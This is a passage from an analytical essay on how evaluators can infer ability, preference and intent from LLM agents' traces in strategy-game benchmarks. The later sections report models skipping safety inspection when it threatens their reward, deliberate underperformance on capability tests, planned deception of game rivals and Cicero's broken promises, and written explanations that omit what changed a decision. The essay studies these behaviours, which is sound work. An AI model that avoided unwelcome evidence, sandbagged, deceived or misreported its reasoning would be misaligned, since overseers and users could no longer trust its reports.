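The central comparison is between the required call and push versions. Both give the agent the same complete, current report, in the same words and at the start of the same turns, but the required call version makes the agent request it. If agents play equally well in both, the benefit comes from having the report rather than from requesting it. If they respond better after the required call, requesting the report may lead them to give it more weight. Requiring calls might also lead a model to make more checks unprompted, because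 its context contains its earlier checks.

Comparing free choice with the reminder would help explain why agents check so rarely. If the reminder alone gets them to check once every 20 turns, they were probably losing track of time. If they read it and still don't check, they may judge that the answer isn't worth a call. The filler version, like the control in the replay test, shows how much of any improvement comes from the interruption itself.

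Some of these effects would be affordable to measure. To detect a difference δ in the average of some measure that varies between games with standard deviation σ, a researcher who wants an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% threshold needs about

*n* = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² (σ/δ)² ≈ 16 (σ/δ)²

games per version. If the difference is as large as the standard deviation, that is 16 games per version and 80 in all, or roughly $2,500 to $18,300 at CivBench's prices. This would suit measures such as the number of voluntary checks per game. The 62 games per version needed to detect a rise in the win rate from 10% to 30% would make 310 in all. Replaying single decisions from saved positions would be cheaper, but it would miss habits that develop over a whole game.

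The researchers should test at least two models, because the Civilization V results suggest that changing how information arrives can help one model and harm another. They could also run the free-choice version with the warning and the 20-turn checks removed from the playbook. Comparing the results with those from the full playbook would show how much of the agents' sparse monitoring depends on that advice.

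## What can an evaluator conclude about ability, preferences and intent?

An evaluator can tell from a complete log that an agent never checked on a rival, but can rarely tell why. Better documentation may solve the problem if the agent didn't know the tool existed, but it won't help if the agent avoided checking because the answer might be unwelcome. That habit could also be dangerous outside a game.

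### Five reasons for a query never made

An agent playing Civilization VI might spend 200 turns on science and never call `get_religion_spread`, the tool that reports how far each religion has spread. France converts most of the world and wins. If the agent's diary mentions only its own research and space programme, at least five explanations fit the trace.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
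|---|---|
| The agent did not know of the query | A copy of the agent cannot say how it would find out which religion is winning |
| It thought it knew the answer | A copy gives a confident but wrong estimate, and looks once it learns that the estimate may be out of date |
| It judged the query not worth the cost | It looks more often when a call is cheaper or a religious defeat would be worse |
| It forgot | Its earlier notes include a plan to look, and a bare reminder is enough to make it do so |
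| It preferred not to know | It declines the answer even when the answer is free, relevant and on offer |

One test can invalidate a later one. For example, an agent that did not know about the tool learns of it from a reminder that names it. The evaluator should therefore use a fresh copy of the agent for each test.

The missing call alone doesn't show which of the five explanations is right, because all five predict it. Reminding the agent can help. Suppose a reminder would prompt a call from 80% of agents that forgot but only 20% of agents that judged the call not worthwhile. If the agent makes the call after the reminder, the odds that it forgot, rather than judged the call not worthwhile, rise fourfold.

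The prior probability that an agent doesn't know about a tool depends on the harness. Ignorance of `get_religion_spread` is unlikely in CivBench, because the playbook that Andrews and colleagues gave their agents names the tool and includes the warning that a religious victory is "invisible without active checking". In a harness with no such guide, ignorance could be the most likely explanation.

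### When does a choice reveal a preference?

Economists often infer preferences from choices. Under the standard theory of *revealed preference*, a shopper who buys *x* when *y* was also on the shelf prefers *x*. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) points out that this follows only if the shopper noticed *y*. Similarly, if an agent raises an army when it could have made peace, an evaluator can infer that it preferred raising the army only if it had noticed that peace was an option.

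Without some assumption about attention, any choice fits any preference, because the agent may have noticed only the option it took. Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that removing an option the agent had not noticed does not change which other options it notices:

Γ(*S*) = Γ(*S* \ *x*) whenever *x* is not in Γ(*S*)

Here *S* is the set of available options, Γ(*S*) is the set of those the agent notices, and *S* \ *x* is *S* without *x*. A rule of this kind is called an *attention filter*.

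The assumption lets the evaluator test whether the agent noticed an option and rejected it. Suppose the agent chooses *x* when *y* is available, but chooses something else when *y* is removed. If the agent had not noticed *y*, removing it would not have changed which options the agent noticed, and the agent would have chosen *x* again. It must therefore have noticed *y* and preferred *x*.

Take an agent that can found a city, raise an army or offer an alliance, and makes these choices:

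| Available options | Choice |
|---|---|
| City, army, alliance | City |
| City, army | City |
| Army, alliance | Army |
| City, alliance | Alliance |

The agent chooses the city over the army, the army over the alliance, and the alliance over the city. A single ranking can explain these choices only if the agent sometimes overlooks options. The agent chooses the city when all three are available, but switches to the alliance when the army is removed, so it must have noticed the army and preferred the city to it.

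The evaluator still cannot tell where the alliance ranks. The agent may like the alliance best but overlook it whenever an army is possible. Or it may like the alliance least but overlook the city when the alliance is the only other option.

Counting choices can give the wrong answer about preferences. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a shopper who likes *t* best, then *x*, *z* and *y*, but visits only the first aisle of a supermarket, which holds two products. When all four are in stock, the aisle holds *y* and *z*, and she buys *z*. If *y* sells out, *x* takes its place and she buys *x*. If *z* then sells out, *t* joins *x* and she buys *t*.

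The shop never puts *x* in the first aisle while it has *y*, so the shopper never buys *x* when *y* is in stock. She prefers *x* to *y*, but an observer might conclude the opposite because she buys *y* when only those two are in stock. Her preference can be inferred from what she buys when items are removed. Removing *y* changes her choice from *z* to *x*, so she prefers *z* to *y*. Removing *z* changes it from *x* to *t*, so she prefers *x* to *z*. An agent's overview screen can act like the first aisle, and this is one way a harness can make a habit look like a preference.

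Evaluators can run this test more easily on a language model than on a shopper, because they can restore a saved position and hide one option. They would need to replay each version many times, since the model's choice may vary by chance. The assumption about attention may also fail, because a shorter list of tools could make each remaining tool more prominent, even if the model had never noticed the hidden one.

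The test works only when removing an option changes the choice. If an agent's choices all fit one ranking, it may have considered every option or noticed only the ones it chose. The test also doesn't explain why an agent overlooked an option. An agent that doesn't know about an option can make the same choices as one that sensibly decides not to investigate it, and both can satisfy the assumption.

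### Can the cost of information explain what an agent overlooks?

In 2015, the economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean identified two conditions under which choices are consistent with an agent that weighs the cost of information against its benefit. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) explains these conditions, which cover how the agent uses information and how it decides what to learn.

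*No Improving Action Switches* requires that the agent could not do better by replacing one action with another every time it takes it. For each action *a* that the agent takes and each alternative *b*,

Σ P(*a*, *ω*) [*u*(*a*, *ω*) − *u*(*b*, *ω*)] ≥ 0

The sum runs over the possible states *ω*. P(*a*, *ω*) is the probability that the state is *ω* and the agent takes action *a*, and *u* is the payoff.

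Suppose half the positions in a saved set contain a real threat. The agent earns a point for defending against a threat or expanding when there is none. If it defends in 60% of the threatened positions and 30% of the safe ones, it passes. If it defended more often in the safe positions than in the threatened ones, it would fail, because it could score higher by expanding every time it now defends.

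The *No Improving Attention Cycles* condition compares an agent's choices across several decision problems. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 point in minor disputes and 4 points in major wars. An agent decides correctly in 80% of the disputes and 60% of the wars, so it averages a total of 0.8 + 2.4 = 3.2 points from one dispute and one war. If it swapped the information it gathers for the two problems, it would average 0.6 + 3.2 = 3.8 points for the same total cost, so no cost of information can explain how it allocates its attention. With more than two problems, the condition also rules out gains from passing the information around any longer cycle.

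These tests need more data than a normal game provides. The evaluator must know how often the agent takes each action in each true state, across several decision problems with known payoffs. A single game contains only one choice at each position, so the evaluator would have to replay saved positions. By the formula used earlier for win rates, detecting a difference between action rates of 60% and 80% would take about 82 replays at each level of stakes. The payoffs would again be hard to estimate.

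An agent can pass both tests without weighing any costs. For example, an agent that never looks at anything can pass by choosing the action that is best on average, because it has no information to swap between problems. A high enough cost of looking would explain its behaviour, and that cost could include a dislike of bad news. The tests can therefore rule out a sensible response to cost as the explanation for a pattern, but they cannot confirm it.

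*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2024) applies conditions of this type to agents built on models such as ChatGPT, LLaMA and Mistral, and concludes that individual agents behave like Bayesian decision-makers with limited attention. Its applications include detecting hate speech, where the agent receives the text it must judge. The result therefore concerns how well an agent uses what it reads, and is little evidence of whether it would ask for something it had not received.

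### What does a failure show about ability?

If an agent never looks for a hidden threat, the trace contains no evidence of how it would have responded to one. Suppose an agent looks in 12 of 20 dangerous positions and responds well in six of them. Its success rate after looking is 50%, but if it had looked every time, it would have responded well in somewhere between 6 and 14 of the 20 positions, or 30% to 70%. Using 50% as the estimate for all 20 assumes the positions where it looked were typical, but an agent may look mainly when it already suspects trouble.

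This kind of selection affects a test of whether models look for safety problems. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, gave four models 900 scenarios about deploying a system in fields such as healthcare and cybersecurity. Each model first chose to inspect the safety evidence or deploy at once. If it inspected, it saw a finding and could halt, proceed or partly fix the problem.

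Claude Opus 4.8 inspected in 96% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%. After inspecting, Opus halted only 53% of the time, while Sonnet halted 74% of the time and o3 71%. Tafveez concludes that caution after inspection is a separate trait from willingness to inspect.

The halt rates are weak evidence for that conclusion, because each model chose which cases to inspect. Opus inspected 85% of the cases with negligible problems and nearly all the others, so about 52% of the findings it saw warranted a halt. Its actual halt rate was almost the same, at 53%. The other models skipped more of the cases with negligible problems, which raised their halt rates. When a finding warranted a halt, Opus and Sonnet halted every time, GPT-5.5 in 94% of cases and o3 in 88%.

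Performance can also change a lot without any change to the model. Engländer and colleagues planted solutions in agents' environments and varied how much one model, gpt-oss-120b, reasoned before acting. When the model saw a solution during command-line tasks, it used or examined it 18% of the time at low effort, 37% at medium and 46% at high. An evaluator who tested only low effort would have seriously underestimated what the model could do.

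An agent that succeeds at a task can do it, but one that fails might still succeed under other conditions. If an agent fails all 30 attempts, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 10%, but only for that prompt, harness and level of effort. To argue that the agent lacks an ability, the evaluator should at least require it to make the query, allow more reasoning and try different instructions. Even then, the agent may not be trying to succeed, since researchers have found that models can deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities.

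### When is a false statement a lie?

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. A query-only agent can easily say something false by accident. If it last checked on Babylon 75 turns ago, it may assure an ally that Babylon is no threat and believe it, which is careless but not a lie.

Broken promises raise the same problem. Suppose an agent promises Scythia on turn 60 that it will not settle nearby, then founds a city near the border on turn 110. This is betrayal if the agent knew it was breaking its promise. If the promise had dropped out of the agent's context and the agent never looked it up, the agent forgot. If the agent had not explored the area and did not know where Scythia's border was, it broke the promise without realising.

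*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) defines deceit more strictly than lying. To be deceitful, a system must misrepresent information it has, intending both to mislead someone and to achieve an objective. The objective can come from outside the system, so an agent instructed to win a game can still be deceitful.

To show why behaviour alone is not enough to establish intent, Shkolnikov imagines a program that tosses two coins. One determines whether it trades on inside information, and the other whether it admits doing so. A quarter of the time, the program trades and denies it. This looks like a cover-up, but the program denies the trade because of a coin toss, not to mislead anyone.

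A better test compares false statements that help the speaker with false statements that don't. For example, a trader who made an illegal trade gains by denying it, but a trader who didn't gains nothing by falsely confessing. A model that favours the false answer equally in both situations may simply be inaccurate, but deception is a better explanation if the model favours it mainly when it helps the speaker. Shkolnikov ran guessing-game and stock-trading experiments on two families of open-weight models. Some apparently deceptive behaviour arose without a deceptive mechanism, but changing what the recipient knew could also change a model's preference for a misleading answer.

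### The plan to deceive Scythia

In one game that Wilkinson discusses in *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke*, the agent's diary described deceiving Scythia, a rival civilisation. Such an entry is better evidence of intent to deceive than friendship followed by an attack, because an agent that attacks a friend may have changed its mind.

An entry's value as evidence depends on when the agent wrote it. Shkolnikov illustrates this with a game in which a model must secretly pick a number, replies only that it has done so, and later reports 7. The report does not show that the model had picked 7 earlier. If the researcher removes all randomness until the final question, the model is in the same state in every run, yet it can report different numbers.

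An agent could likewise attack Scythia and only then describe the earlier friendship as a trick. The dated diary entries can help rule this out. If the plan appears before the offer of friendship, the agent cannot have invented it afterwards to explain the attack.

The plan may still have been a fluke of random sampling. An evaluator could return to the turn before the diary entry and replay from there 30 times. If most replays contain a similar plan, the agent has a stable tendency to deceive in that position. If none do, the agent probably produces such a plan less than 10% of the time. Even a fluke can have consequences, because the agent may later read the plan in its diary and carry it out.

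The evaluator could also apply Shkolnikov's comparison. If the agent offers friendship in 40% of positions where it plans an attack and 40% of positions where it doesn't, the offers are probably not part of a trick. A much higher rate in positions where it plans an attack would suggest that they are.

Even a clear plan to deceive Scythia would show little about whether the agent would deceive its user. The game rewards winning, and players often mislead their rivals. CivBench's rivals are computer opponents, so the plan would deceive no person. But it would show that the model can plan to deceive when its task rewards deception, which matters to anyone who wants it to negotiate on their behalf.

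### Was Cicero honest?

The best-known dispute about an AI's honesty in a strategy game concerns Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022. Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. A planner chooses Cicero's moves and predicts those of the player Cicero is talking to, and a language model writes messages that fit these moves.

Meta's researchers described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the people it spoke to. They designed its messages to match its plans, but it updated those plans as the game went on. On this view, most of its broken promises resulted from changes of plan.

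Peter Park and colleagues disagreed in a later survey of AI deception. They cite a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea and then promised England protection against such a move. They argue that this was planned deception, because the conflicting promises overlapped.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Shkolnikov explains that Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, without requiring the system to have beliefs or goals. By that standard, a program that regularly breaks its promises may count as deceptive even if every message matched its plan when it was sent.

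Cicero's plans are separate from its messages, so it is easier to check whether its promises were false when it made them than it is for most language models. A researcher with full records could compare each promise with the move Cicero planned when it sent the message. If the two conflicted, the promise was already false. If they matched and the plan changed later, Cicero broke a promise that had been accurate. A researcher with only the conversation cannot always tell these cases apart.

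### Preferring not to know

People sometimes avoid information because it would make a selfish choice harder to justify. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) studied this in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* with versions of the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money both receive. In the basic version, the dictator could take $6 and leave the other player $1, or give each player $5. About three quarters of dictators chose $5 each.

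In another version, the dictators still got $6 or $5 but did not know which choice was better for the other player. They could click a button to find out for free, but nearly half didn't. Dictators who care only about money have no reason to click, but only about a quarter had chosen selfishly when they knew the consequences. This suggests that some people who would have chosen fairly if they had known the consequences preferred not to find out, although the groups were small.

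Tafveez looked for the same behaviour in language models. The prompt always offers the chance to inspect, so a model can't miss it through lack of knowledge or lose track of it many turns later. In a follow-up experiment on 50 scenarios, Tafveez separately varied the penalty for inspecting and what inspecting would lead to. Successful deployment was worth 100 points.

| Model | Inspected when free | Free, but with a duty to fix problems and possible delay or cancellation | Inspected at a cost of 60 points |
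|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 90% | 32% |

The threat of cancellation discouraged inspection much more than the duty to fix problems did. When Tafveez kept the duty but removed the threat, o3's inspection rate rose from 40% to 86% and Sonnet's from 90% to 96%. Most of o3's avoidance therefore came from the threat to its reward, which is consistent with o3 judging that inspection was not worth the possible loss.

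The remaining 14-point drop for o3 could reflect a mild preference not to know, or a judgement that the duty would be expensive. For GPT-5.5 and Opus, adding a duty when inspection cost 60 points raised the inspection rate, to 47% and 92%, whereas deliberate ignorance would have lowered it. Tafveez suggests that the duty may have made inspection seem like a required procedure.

The models responded less to probability than to cost or severity. Raising the chance of a problem from 10% to 70% increased inspection by at most 21 percentage points. This may be less irrational than it sounds. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150 and halting earned nothing. If every problem of probability *p* would cause a failure, inspecting at cost *c* gains

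(100 − 100*p* − *c*) − (100 − 250*p*) = 150*p* − *c*

At 10%, the gain covers two of the four numerical costs that Tafveez used (0, 10, 30 and 60 points), and at 70% it covers all four. A model that followed this rule would therefore inspect 50 percentage points more often. But if only medium- and high-severity problems caused failures, its inspection rate across all scenarios would rise by about 25 percentage points, close to Sonnet's rise of 21.

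Tafveez's labelling program classed none of the models' stated reasons as deliberate ignorance. This is weak evidence because the program labelled any comparison of gains and losses as expected-value reasoning, and every prompt included numbers to compare. The experiments that varied cost and duty are more informative, but they don't show whether an agent would avoid unwelcome answers in a long game where nobody offers it a choice to inspect.

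### What the trace leaves out

A trace records what a tool returned, but not whether the agent used it. For example, Engländer and colleagues counted a planted solution as used or examined only if one of the agent's commands referred to it, so their figures do not distinguish agents that rejected the solution from agents that overlooked it.

Written reasoning can help an evaluator, but it may leave out what changed the decision. In cases where models had skipped diffuse background records, Tafveez instead told them that a named report might exist. This change altered 48% to 80% of the decisions, depending on the model, but only 20% to 68% of the new explanations mentioned it. In other cases, Tafveez raised the chance of a problem to 70%. Sonnet mentioned the increase in more than 90% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases.

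These rates come from cases that Tafveez selected because a change might matter, so they do not show how often explanations mislead in general. The CivBench diary needs similar caution, since the agent may have given a reason only because the form required one.

An evaluator can test whether an answer affected the agent's decision by changing the answer in replays. For example, the evaluator could change a report that Babylon is 30 turns from victory to say 200 turns, and keep everything else the same. If the agent diverts its cities in 60% of replays with the true report and 20% with the altered one, the report affected its decision. If both rates are 60%, the agent may have ignored the report or had another reason to divert its cities, such as an army at its border. The evaluator would then have to remove the army and run the comparison again.
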